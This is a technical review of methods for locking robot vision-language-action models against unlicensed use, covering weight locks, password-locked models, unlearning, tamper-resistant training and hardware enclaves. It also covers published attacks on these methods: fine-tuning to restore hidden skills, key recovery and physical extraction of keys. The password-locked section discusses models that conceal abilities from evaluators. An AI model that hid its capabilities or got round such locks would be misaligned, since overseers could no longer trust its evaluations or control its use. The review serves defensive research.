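The paper proves that removing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies a bound on the variance of the outputs by about (1 − α)^L. Removing 5% of the weights in each of 152 layers makes this factor about 0.0004. The experiments are more convincing than this proof, because a classifier picks the category with the highest score, however small the scores are.

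In the most relevant experiment, the team tried to repair the locked model by fine-tuning it on up to 20% of the original kind of data. The fine-tuned model scored at most 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.6%, 91.3% and 88.9% for the model with the key.

These figures show that one kind of repair worked badly, but they don't show that the lock made the forbidden ability hard to obtain, because replacing the locked model was easier than repairing it. 20% of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 pictures, and even a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many usually scores above 80%. An attacker would therefore do much better by training a new model than by repairing the stolen one. The image models in AdaLoc's main adaptation tests also started from public weights that anyone can download, so an attacker could build a substitute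 from those.

The key would also be large for a robot model. A key made up of five per cent of π0's 3.3 billion weights would contain 165 million weights and take up 330 MB at two bytes each. The paper puts the secure memory available on a common type of device at about 10 MB. AdaLoc also locks the whole model, so a kitchen robot without a licence would lose harmless skills such as stirring as well as dangerous ones such as cutting.

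The team tested only classifiers and warns that keys may be less stable in generative models, where ability is more spread out. π0 is a generative model, and related methods are used to produce images and video. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protection for image and video models, identifies a shortage of defences that act inside the model before misuse occurs.

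### A patch in the corner of the picture

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock whose key is a particular small patch of pixels in the input image. The lock adds a detector neuron that responds strongly to the patch and hardly at all to ordinary pictures, and a disruptor that spoils the model's output unless the detector responds. The software of a licensed kitchen arm would paste the patch into a corner of each camera image.

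In the basic version, the disruptor replaces b, a list of constants that the last layer adds to its scores, with unhelpful constants c. If the detector sends a signal g, and γ is its signal when the patch is present, the layer adds

c + (g / γ) · (b − c)

With no signal, this equals c and the classifier fails. The full signal changes it to b, which restores the original model. The maker edits these weights directly, without training or data, so it could give each kitchen a different patch.

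The detector's own weights point in a random direction in the space of the model's features. When there are many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything the model normally sees, so an ordinary picture is unlikely to trigger it. Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. For a large number of features D, their formula comes to roughly

P(false alarm) ≤ V / (D · (Δ − ‖μ‖)²)

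where V is the total variance of the features, μ is their average and Δ is the response that counts as an alarm. The limit falls as the number of features grows, provided their total variance doesn't grow as fast.

A second limit applies to a detector that is already in the model. The maker shows it m independent pictures and counts the false alarms, n. Then

P(false alarm) ≤ 1 − max_ε [((m − n)/m − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))]

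With 2,000 pictures and no false alarms, this guarantees a false-alarm rate below about 4.3%. A million pictures would lower that limit to 0.23%, or about one picture in 430. At that rate, a robot arm that takes in two new images a second could still unlock accidentally every few minutes. The true rate may be far lower, and in the team's own detector tests no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger.

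The team tried the method on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two models that locate objects in pictures. In the team's graphs, models unlocked through the more general version of the lock performed close to the originals. A detector placed in an early layer may have too few features to be reliable, while in a late layer the patch grows large enough to cover useful parts of the picture.

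Both proofs concern ordinary pictures and don't cover pictures an attacker designs to set off the detector. The same patch works on any picture, so one leaked copy would unlock every arm that accepts it. According to Sutton and colleagues, deleting the detector doesn't help a thief, because the original constants are no longer in the file. But ResNet50 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, so its basic lock hides only 1,000 constants in a model of about 25 million parameters. Someone with labelled pictures might learn replacements quickly. The team recommends combining several hidden detectors and disruptors, and says that in its experience even mild attempts at hiding make a lock hard to find and remove.

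### The same locks against three attackers

| Lock | Query access | Device access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locket | Attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time | Outside its design | The base model is unlocked |
| K-OTG | Wrong keys worked for at most 10% of prompts | Needs a hidden secret and a step the owner can't remove | Claims no protection |
| AdaLoc | Guessing level without the key | Needs protected memory for the key | Retraining recovered 6% to 28% accuracy |
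| Sutton and colleagues' lock | No false alarms in the detector tests | Needs a hidden patch | Needs well-hidden changes to the weights |

All of these methods have trouble with an attacker who has the device, because a licensed arm has to contain whatever unlocks it. The second-hand arm in the restaurant would have AdaLoc's missing weights or the secret patch stored somewhere inside, and other software or hardware would have to hide them. The methods are more useful against a thief who copies the locked file from somewhere else and never touches a licensed machine.

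### How few demonstrations restore a skill

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether a developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities could miss some that the model has but doesn't show. To create models with known hidden abilities, they trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to break the locks by fine-tuning the models on good answers without using the password.

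The models had about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a page of code. On code criticism, the unlocked model still performed much worse than it did with the password.

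So few examples could be enough if the model had kept its mathematical skill all along, because it would only have to stop imitating a weak student. Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the examples came from a weaker language model, the locked model surpassed that model but stayed below its own hidden level of skill.

Fine-tuning on examples from one branch of mathematics also restored ability in the others, often even when each subject had its own password. This is a problem for a maker who wants separate keys for separate skills. If robot models behave the same way, a kitchen that fine-tuned its robot on demonstrations of cutting might also unlock skills it had never demonstrated.

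The team also tried unlocking models without demonstrations, by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This often worked for code but did badly in mathematics when the model's visible behaviour was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. One method used 32,000 attempts, in 50 rounds of 640. A robot arm that needed 30 seconds per attempt would take 11 days of continuous operation, although a simulator or several arms could shorten that.

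One explanation for these results is that the lock was shallow because Greenblatt and colleagues added it to a finished model. To test this, they trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start of training. Those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the team still considered the total small.

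They made no special effort to resist attack, so their results underestimate what a lock can achieve. A 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal features are disrupted when it begins to produce forbidden output. According to He and colleagues, this made locked skills harder to recover but damaged skills meant to stay available.

### Training that resists retraining

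Other researchers have tried to make fine-tuning fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress. The team reported that its safeguards still worked after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined such defences and found that small changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat them. A model trained to resist simulated attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to slightly different ones.

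Work from 2025 has had more success by keeping the unwanted ability out of the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues studied unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose something it knows. They found that a few steps of fine-tuning could reverse it, even when the model had learned to imitate one that never had the knowledge. But when a fresh network learned only from the unlearned model's outputs, the hidden ability mostly didn't transfer. The strongest version of their method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

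In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about these threats, more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods applied after training. The filtering didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

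Three hundred million tokens is far more than the handful of examples that unlocked the password-locked models, but here the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. For the kitchen arm, the method would mean removing every demonstration of cutting from the training data and supplying the skill separately to licensed kitchens, so an attacker with the remaining weights would have no hidden cutting skill to recover.

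How much filtering would help depends on how hard it is to teach a model to cut. If cutting took hours of data, like the tasks Physical Intelligence tried with π0, an attacker facing a filtered model would need only some hours of demonstrations instead of a few demonstrations. That is a much smaller obstacle than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. To do better, a maker would need a model that is easy to teach most new skills but hard to teach cutting.

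### Unlearning in a robot model

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, applied unlearning to two robot models, OpenVLA and a variant of π0 called π0-FAST. Their method needs examples of the behaviour to remove, examples to keep and near misses that should also stay intact. It changes selected layers of the visual encoder, then the part that passes visual features to the language backbone, and finally the upper layers that produce actions. Training minimises

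L_retain + λ₁ · L_feat − λ₂ · L_forget − λ₃ · L_mismatch

The first two terms preserve the model's ordinary actions and visual features. The others reward errors on the unwanted examples and push the model away from its old responses to them. The three constants λ set the relative weights of the terms.

OpenVLA's accuracy on the unwanted behaviour fell by 0.88, but its accuracy on behaviour it was meant to keep also fell by 0.21. It succeeded in 78% of ordinary tasks and still did something unsafe or forbidden in 5% of the relevant tests. A cruder method that only pushes the model away from the unwanted examples was equally safe, but the model then succeeded in only 40% of tasks. π0-FAST had similar results, with 75% success and 6% violations.

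Changing one part of the network wasn't enough. The violation rate was 12% when the researchers altered only the visual encoder and 8% when they altered only the language backbone. The unwanted behaviour was evidently spread across the model. A maker who hoped to lock a robot's cutting skill by protecting only the action expert of a model like π0 might face the same difficulty, although π0's structure is different.

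Unlearned behaviour sometimes returns when a user compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. With VLA-Forget, the violation rate on OpenVLA rose from 5% to 6% with 8-bit weights and to 8% with 4-bit weights. With the cruder method, it rose to 12% and 16% respectively. This test is useful because people often compress robot models to run them on small computers, but it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to bring the behaviour back.

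VLA-Forget's main results measure recovery after compression, not after fine-tuning on the forbidden skill, so they don't show how many demonstrations an attacker would need to restore the skill. Ranjan and Polyzou describe the method as approximate, with no guarantee that it erases anything, and leave open whether it removes knowledge or mainly stops the model from acting on it. If it mostly stops the behaviour, experience with language models suggests that a few good demonstrations might bring it back. Ranjan and Polyzou also warn that people could use selective unlearning to remove safety constraints, so someone with the weights might use it to remove the lock.

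### What it costs to fine-tune an open VLA

The 2024 OpenVLA paper reports adapting the model to new robot tasks with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. If each demonstration lasted half a minute, that would be 5 to 75 minutes of recorded movement per task.

The developers compared training all seven billion parameters with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights:

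| Method | Parameters trained | Memory | Average task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.2 billion | 163 GB | 69.7% |
| LoRA | 98 million | 60 GB | 68.2% |

Fine-tuning OpenVLA with LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, which would cost $20 to $30 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The original training took about 21,500 A100 hours, so fine-tuning used less than a thousandth of the computing. The light form of fine-tuning for π0 needs less memory than OpenVLA's.

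These figures come from developers who knew the model well and chose tasks that suited it. A beginner would probably need more attempts. The figures also leave out the arm, the cameras and the setup time. They measure how quickly a model learns a new task, which may take longer than unlocking one it has already learned. They suggest that the need for computing power would not stop a patient attacker who has an open robot model and a suitable arm.

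### Differences between robots and chatbots

A lock could last longer on a robot model than on a language model. Good answers for a language model are easy to copy from the internet or from another model, but someone usually has to record robot demonstrations with a real arm or build a simulation. Recordings from one arm may not suit another with different joints or cameras. Trial and error is also slow and can break things. An attacker without a robot therefore faces obstacles that don't appear in the language experiments, at least until someone else publishes suitable recordings or an unlocked model.

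Other differences favour the attacker. One recording of someone slicing an onion contains hundreds of actions, so it may be as informative as the long texts that quickly unlocked language models. The attacker also needs the skill to work on only one robot arm in one room, while the researchers usually measured recovery over hundreds of varied questions.

A locked robot can also fail more dangerously than a locked chatbot. Locket's model can return a message that the user isn't authorised, and AdaLoc's classifier can give wrong answers without hurting anyone. In a robot model, weights set to zero might produce nearly constant commands, which could leave the arm still or send it to one fixed position. Scrambled features could make the arm move erratically.

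## Hardware-backed locks: designs, measured costs and known failures

Engineers use secure hardware to stop the owner of a licensed kitchen arm from extracting the secret that unlocks it. The restaurant with a second-hand arm is a hard test for such hardware, because the restaurant can keep the arm on a bench for months and attach instruments to it.

### From power-on to the first slice

Protection starts with secure boot. The maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the processor, which nobody can reset. Each time the arm starts, code built into the chip checks that the first piece of software carries the maker's signature. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system, so the owner can't install a modified system that copies the weights. This assumes that the built-in code has no mistakes, since the maker can't correct it in arms already sold,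 and that the owner can't disturb the processor so that it skips a check.

In remote attestation, the maker's server sends the arm a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and a fingerprint of the running software. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it. An owner who extracts that key can use an ordinary computer to sign false reports that the server will accept as genuine.

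If the server accepts the report, it sends the key for the weight file, encrypted so that only the attested software can read it. The maker then relies on that software having no fault that leaks the key. Giving each arm its own key limits the damage from a leak, but every arm runs the same weights, so an owner who decrypts one copy has the model used by all of them.

The arm then decrypts the weights and runs the model. If it does this inside a TEE, the protected memory must withstand hostile software on the same computer, instruments attached to the circuit board, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory.

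Licences can also expire. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, suggest that a maker could set a validity period or a maximum number of inferences, after which the protected software shuts down. An arm that runs two inferences a second would use up a million-inference licence in about 17 eight-hour days. The arm has to keep the count in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state, and a validity period needs a clock that the owner can't set back.

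Revocation takes effect only when the arm connects to the maker's servers, so an owner who cuts the network cable can keep using the current licence until it expires. Shorter licences reduce that delay, but they also leave kitchen owners who follow the rules without a robot when the internet fails. If the robot is holding a knife when its licence expires, the controller has to bring the blade to rest before the model shuts down.

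### What a robot computer can protect

NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which many robots use, support part of this chain. The documentation for the Orin generation covers secure boot, disk encryption and OP-TEE, a small secure operating system that runs in TrustZone, Arm's older kind of TEE. Secure boot does nothing until the robot's maker burns the fuses, so a company that builds its product around a development kit and skips this step has no chain.

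TrustZone also has too little memory for a robot model. OP-TEE has 32 MB and typically no access to the graphics processor. At two bytes per weight, π0 takes up 6.6 GB, about 200 times as much. The maker could supply the cutting skill as a separate adapter, but one the size of OpenVLA's LoRA weights (98 million parameters) would still need 196 MB. Abdollahi and colleagues also note that vendors restrict what runs in TrustZone because past flaws in it led to serious attacks.

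A Jetson's TEE can therefore protect the decryption key, but the weights must be in ordinary memory while the graphics processor uses them. Preventing the owner from reading that memory then depends mainly on secure boot and a well-configured operating system. These measures would probably stop an untrained owner with a screwdriver and a laptop, but perhaps not a specialist.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, can extend a TEE to the graphics processor, but the RTX 4090 that produced the 27 ms figure can't. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say in *Amulet* that most TEEs with enough memory for large models are still limited to cloud hardware. There seems to be no published test of a VLA running inside a TEE on any of these machines. Existing measurements come from image classifiers and language models.

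### Masked weights on an ordinary graphics card

Amulet gets around the memory limit by keeping the weights outside the TEE in disguised form. The TEE decrypts the model once and multiplies the weights W of each layer i by secret random matrices Q:

W̃_i = Q_(i−1)⁻¹ · W_i · Q_i

The graphics card has access only to the disguised weights W̃. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the card runs every layer, and the TEE removes the disguise from the result.

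As an example with single numbers, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 6 and the two secrets are 2 and 5. The card stores ½ × 6 × 5 = 15. The TEE multiplies an input of 3 by 2 to get 6, the card multiplies that by 15 to get 90, and dividing by 5 gives 18, which is 3 × 6. In a deep network, each layer's second secret cancels against the next layer's first secret.

An owner could try to work out the secrets by feeding in chosen images, so the TEE also subtracts fresh random numbers from each input, and the card adds back a prepared correction after the first layer. The masking doesn't cancel as easily in steps such as max(x, 0), so Amulet hides their inputs among random numbers in a larger matrix, shuffles it, applies the step and then extracts the results. This procedure accounts for most of the extra computing.

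Mao and colleagues tested 12 models on a laptop with an RTX 2070 Super graphics card. Protected inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference, and about 2.9 times as long for the GPT-2 language models. For the kitchen arm, the worst case would be:

27 ms × 4.8 = 130 ms

Amulet's 130 ms is about a quarter of the half second of movement that the arm executes from each chunk, so ordinary cutting could continue without a pause. At a slowdown of 2.9 times, each chunk would take 78 ms. Amulet was 8 to 9 times faster than running a whole model inside the TEE, which implies a slowdown of roughly 22 to 43 times for that approach, or between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds per chunk. That is too slow, because each chunk covers only half a second of movement. Even 130 ms spans almost four camera frames, so the arm would need some other system to stop the blade when a hand comes near.

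Mao and colleagues did not measure Amulet on a robot model, and π0 may not slow down by the same factor. π0's language backbone uses operations that GPT-2 lacks, such as rotary position encoding, and these might need their own masks. Amulet's disguised models also take up more space, with the largest image classifier growing from 223 MB to 677 MB.

Preparation time could be a bigger obstacle. Every inference needs fresh masks, and the latency figures exclude the time needed to make them. For the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, making the masks took 0.72 seconds per inference, so a day of 57,600 inferences would need 11.6 hours of preparation. Mao and colleagues suggest making them during idle time, which a kitchen arm has at night. But π0 is more than 25 times larger than that GPT-2 and runs its action expert ten times per chunk.

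Amulet returns only a label, such as "cat", and withholds the scores, which gives an attacker little to copy. A robot needs every number in its action chunk, so its owner sees much more. Rounding errors might also matter more for a robot. They reached 0.017 in the largest GPT-2, and Amulet removed them with an extra normalising layer that leaves the ranking of words unchanged but would change a robot's joint angles.

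The team also claims to prove that the disguised weights reveal no information about the originals, but its argument shows only that many different sets of weights could have produced the same disguised ones. Zero information would also require those sets to be equally likely. Multiplying by invertible matrices preserves a matrix's rank, the number of its rows that are independent, so the disguised weights reveal at least that much. This leak is probably harmless, but researchers have broken several earlier masking schemes by finding patterns their designers had missed, so Amulet's proof needs outside checking before a maker relies on it.

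### Hiding only what a thief can't replace

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, save time by protecting only part of the model. They consider an attacker who starts from the public model that the maker built on, copies in whatever private weights are exposed, and trains the result on answers from the protected model. The team gives each tensor, or block of weights, a score:

score = (average contribution to reducing the training error) × (1 − similarity)

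Similarity measures how closely the private and public versions attend to the same parts of an image. A tensor scores highly if it matters to the model and has changed since the public version. TensorShield protects the high-scoring tensors by placing them in the TEE or by masking them, whichever runs faster on that device. It stops adding tensors when the attacker's copy would be only slightly better than if the whole model were hidden, for example by one percentage point.

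In tests with four networks and two types of device, TensorShield was on average 5.85 times faster than methods that protect every layer, and at best 25.35 times faster. These ratios compare protected models with each other, so they can't be applied to the arm's 27 ms. The team reports almost the same security as protecting every layer, and says that protecting only the first or last few layers leaves much more for a thief to use.

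This could suit a maker that starts from π0 and adds a private cutting skill, since most of the unprotected weights would be public anyway. But Sun and colleagues limit their attacker to queries amounting to 1% of the training data. If the maker taught cutting with 20 hours of recordings, that limit would be 12 minutes, and a restaurant that owns a working arm can record far more than that in a morning.

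### A larger protected area on Arm chips

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would remove the need to split or disguise the model. It lets a device create a "realm", a virtual computer whose memory the main operating system can't read. The realm can be as large as the device's memory allows. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the realm boots, proves through attestation what software it contains, and receives the model over an encrypted connection. Ordinary applications can send inputs to the realm and read its outputs, but they can't read the model's weights.

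The team ran eight models in a realm, the largest a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The models needed 17% to 22% more processor instructions than in an unprotected virtual machine. The language model took 97.4 billion instructions per request instead of 81.9 billion. Most of the overhead came from the extra steps whenever control passes between the realm and the rest of the system.

These figures are a poor guide to the arm's speed. No chip supported CCA when the team did this work, so it used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but doesn't predict running time. The models also ran without a graphics processor, and π0 would take much longer than 27 ms on a CPU alone. Arm plans to let realms use graphics processors, and researchers have built prototypes.

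CCA doesn't guarantee that the realm will keep running, because the main system still controls how much processor time it gets. An owner can't read the model, which protects the maker's property, but can deny it processor time, so a safety stop shouldn't depend on the realm. The team's design also doesn't protect the input. An owner could feed the model false camera images, perhaps showing a chopping board where there is a person's arm.

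### A key inside the accelerator

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the key in the chip that does the arithmetic and publish the rest of the model. Their lock acts on one block of a transformer, between a layer that produces thousands of intermediate numbers and the layer that combines them. The published file stores the second layer's weights in a secret order, and a small circuit in the chip shuffles the intermediate numbers to match.

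Suppose the layer should multiply 2 by 10 and 5 by 1, which gives a total of 25. The published file stores the weights in the order 1, 10. A licensed chip swaps the inputs to 5, 2 and gets 25 again. An unlicensed chip leaves them as 2, 5 and gets 52. In full, the locked block computes

Y = σ(X · W_up · P) · R · K · (Kᵀ · Rᵀ · Pᵀ · W_down)

where X is the input, σ is the layer's nonlinear function and W_up and W_down are the original weights. P moves the most influential neurons to the front, R mixes their values, and K is the secret shuffle. The matrices with a raised T undo the others, so with the right key the output is the same as before.

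Large models can withstand a lot of random damage, so the lock has to target the few neurons that matter most. But if only a few neurons mattered, an attacker could find their correct order and ignore the rest. The lock therefore also mixes the values, which spreads the importance across the whole key.

Li and colleagues locked four language models of four to eight billion parameters by shuffling numbers inside them. All four became unusable with random wrong keys, and a key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. They then tried to recover the key by comparing the locked model with a working one, as the owner of a licensed robot arm could. The attacks restored at most 86% of the positions when the lock covered 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. In one of the models, they recovered the entire key of an older type of lock, which flips the signs of numbers instead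 of shuffling them.

Each attack ran for no more than two hours on one graphics card, which is a short test given that an owner might have months to try to break the lock. The team accepts that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the entire locked block. It argues, without giving measurements, that fine-tuning around a wrong key could cost more than training from scratch.

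LLA would need a new chip because no current Jetson contains the shuffling circuit. LLA presents an activated chip as a licence for all of an owner's present and future models. This would be convenient for selling subscriptions, but to license cutting and stirring separately, the maker would need a different key for each.

### Using the quirks of existing chips

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues at Cambridge tried to tie models to hardware that people already have. Their "hard" lock scrambles the weights using a fingerprint of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it needs for certain operations. Without the fingerprint, the model performs no better than guessing.

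The fingerprint has to be hard to guess. In the best version of the lock, trying every fingerprint of b bits on a small image classifier would take 1.3 × 2^b seconds. The clock fingerprint has fewer than 20 bits. Even at 20, the search would take about 16 days on one machine, so an attacker with months of access to the hardware would have more than enough time. The contents of a chip's memory at power-on provide over 256 bits, too many to search, but existing firmware doesn't give access to them.

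Unscrambling the small test models took about a second, and it happens only at start-up. The time grows in proportion to model size, so π0 might need several minutes to load but would then run at full speed.

A "soft" lock trains the model to work well in one number format and badly in another. The training minimises

L(f_a(x), y) + λ · (ε − L(f_u(x), y))²

where f_a is the model on authorised hardware, f_u is the same model on other hardware, and L measures the error on an input x with the correct answer y. The second term pushes the unauthorised error towards a chosen high value ε, and λ sets its weight. One classifier was 91% accurate with 16-bit numbers and about 30% accurate with 8-bit integers.

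Unlicensed hardware can imitate the authorised format, but the model then runs more slowly. For a language model, the delay grew by a factor of about 1.9. If π0 behaved the same way, its delay would rise from 27 ms to 51 ms, which hardly matters for an arm that can tolerate an eighteenfold increase. Soft locks might protect a company that sells cheap, fast inference, but they are a poor way to stop a single robot from cutting.

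### Who the designs leave out

| Design | What the team tested | What the owner must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amulet | 12 models on a laptop | See inside the TEE |
| TensorShield | Four networks on two types of device | Use side channels against the TEE |
| Arm CCA | Eight models in a simulator | Use physical attacks or side channels |
| LLA | Four language models | Read the key in the chip |
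| Cambridge locks | Mainly small image classifiers | Get hold of an authorised machine |

The last column describes much of what a determined owner would try. The restaurant already has an authorised machine, so the Cambridge locks don't apply to it. The other four teams assume that secrets stored in the hardware can't be extracted, and test what happens outside it. That's a reasonable way to divide up the research, but their results don't show how long a locked arm would withstand a physical attack.

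### Licences tied to a machine

Some proposals build on this hardware to control who can use a model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a standard for running language models on personal and office computers. Its two authors are independent researchers who want to take the standard to the standards bodies IEEE and ISO. The first author has applied for patents on several parts of it.

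In the proposed scheme, a device proves its identity through attestation and receives a licence token. The token contains the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that device's secure hardware can read it. Someone who copies the weight file or the token to another computer can't use them. The device loads the decrypted weights into the software that runs the model without writing them to disk, but an owner might still read them from working memory. One type of hardware the proposal accepts, the TPM, is a chip that stores keys and signs reports but can't run a neural network.

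Vinjam and Narukulla also propose a signed certificate for every answer, recording which weights and device produced it. These certificates could give accident investigators some of the records they need.

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, has published software. Its Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). A server called a key broker checks reports from the processor and, where required, the graphics chip, and confirms that their certificates have not been revoked. It then encrypts the key for that particular launch of the software. Builders can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

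Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, contrasts this with ordinary confidential computing, which protects customers' data from the model. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, he describes a company that wants to run an AI agent on its own machines, while the model's provider wants only an approved application to use the weights. The maker of the kitchen arm, whose customer's machine has a blade, is in the same position as the provider.

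OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel cloud servers, but the public demonstration is a single ordinary Python program that uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic but not the hardware. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

The conditions in such a manifest cover only the machine and its software, so they can't distinguish a harmless request from a dangerous one. But the maker could require the approved software to check each request, and release the weights only to machines that run it. This may do more to prevent misuse than hiding the weights, because the owner of an attested arm would have to defeat the hardware protection before removing the check, whereas a person who downloads an open model can just delete it.

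In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024), James Petrie proposes offline licensing, under which AI chips would stop working unless they held a current licence from a regulator. He thinks a firmware update could add this to chips that already have features such as secure memory and protection against reinstalling older firmware, and that the H100 appears to qualify.

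Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design but argues that they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a fair argument for his purpose, stopping unregulated training of frontier models on large clusters. It doesn't carry over to robots, because someone who wants to misuse a kitchen arm needs to unlock only one chip. A chip licence also couldn't block cutting without blocking stirring.

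### Failures since 2024

Researchers have broken the hardware behind these schemes several times since 2024. *BadRAM* (2024) showed that someone who controls a server and briefly handles its memory modules could bypass AMD's SEV-SNP protection and fake its attestation with about $10 of equipment. AMD responded with firmware updates. In *WireTap* (2025), researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to its memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) extended this kind of attack to newer memory and extracted keys that would let an attacker pass off unprotected work on an NVIDIA graphics processor as protected.

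Other attacks needed no tools attached to the circuit board. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recovered model weights from TEEs by watching how encrypted memory changed, which required control of the computer's system software. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recovered the masked weights of split language models by comparing them with public weights, which required only access to ordinary memory that every owner can read.

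In early 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-0148) in a recovery mode of its Jetson Orin computers, which are used in robots. The flaw let someone with physical access load untrusted software. On a robot that keeps its model weights in ordinary memory, a flaw like this could expose the whole model. NVIDIA released an update, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw has a good reason not to install it.

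The attacks on memory targeted servers with plug-in memory modules, so they don't transfer directly to a kitchen arm. A Jetson's memory chips are soldered beside the processor, which makes them harder to reach. But TrustZone by itself isolates protected memory without encrypting it, so an owner who did reach the chips might have less protection to defeat.

Intel and AMD generally don't design their TEEs to defend against such physical attacks. That is easier to accept in a data centre, where guards and locked doors limit access, than in a restaurant that owns the machine. The attack takes rare skills, but a thousand dollars of equipment is cheap compared with most robot arms. A maker that finds the risk of a published copy too high could keep the weights on its own servers instead.

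## Remote servers and signed commands

A maker that keeps the weights on its own server doesn't have to trust the customer's hardware. Another approach, which can be used wherever the model runs, is to check each command for permission before it reaches the motors. Both methods work outside the neural network, so the maker doesn't have to train a restriction into the weights.

### Delays between server and robot

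*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates how long π0 would take to produce a chunk on different computers and over different connections. The estimates come from a mathematical model of chips and networks, not from tests on robots, and they leave out the time cameras and motors need. The server in each case uses a B100, a data-centre chip.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
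| Jetson Thor computer on the robot | None | 52.6 ms |
| Nearby server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Nearby server | 5G | 27.8 ms |
| Nearby server | 4G | 73.0 ms |
| Cloud server | Wired, fast | 23.4 ms |
| Cloud server | 4G, slow | 273.4 ms |

The server is usually faster than the robot's own computer because the B100 saves more time than the network adds. Even the slowest connection would be fast enough for the kitchen arm to do ordinary cutting, since each chunk covers half a second of movement. An arm that has to respond to every camera frame has only 33 ms, so both 4G connections would be too slow. The estimates assume steady networks, but real connections sometimes stall.

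*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports a similar advantage for four models. With servers connected over Wi-Fi 7, delays were up to about three times shorter than on a Jetson Thor. The paper also cites earlier work in which running the model on board cut a robot's battery life by up to 45%, which matters for a walking robot but not for a kitchen arm that plugs into the wall.

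Makers therefore have commercial reasons to use servers, but these may weaken. According to *VLA-HWBench* (2026), better hardware is making it more feasible to run these models on the robot. In its tests, the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in delay, and the number of steps a model used to generate its actions mattered more. So a company may be able to run even a large model on the robot, and its main reason for keeping the model on a server would then be to control access.

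### Splitting the model in two

A provider can also keep only part of the model on its server. With π0, the natural split is to run the large part that processes images and instructions on the server and the action expert on the robot. The robot then has to download the large part's intermediate results for every chunk of actions. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* gives download times of 12.4 ms over a very fast cable, 43.7 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 257.7 ms over 5G. This split was always slower than running everything on the server, and often slower than running everything on the robot.

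Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, avoided the wait by training a model specifically for a split. A backbone based on OpenVLA runs in the cloud and turns an image and an instruction into features that describe the task. A small action head on the robot combines the latest features it has received with the current camera image:

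â_t = g(h_(t−k), v(o_t))

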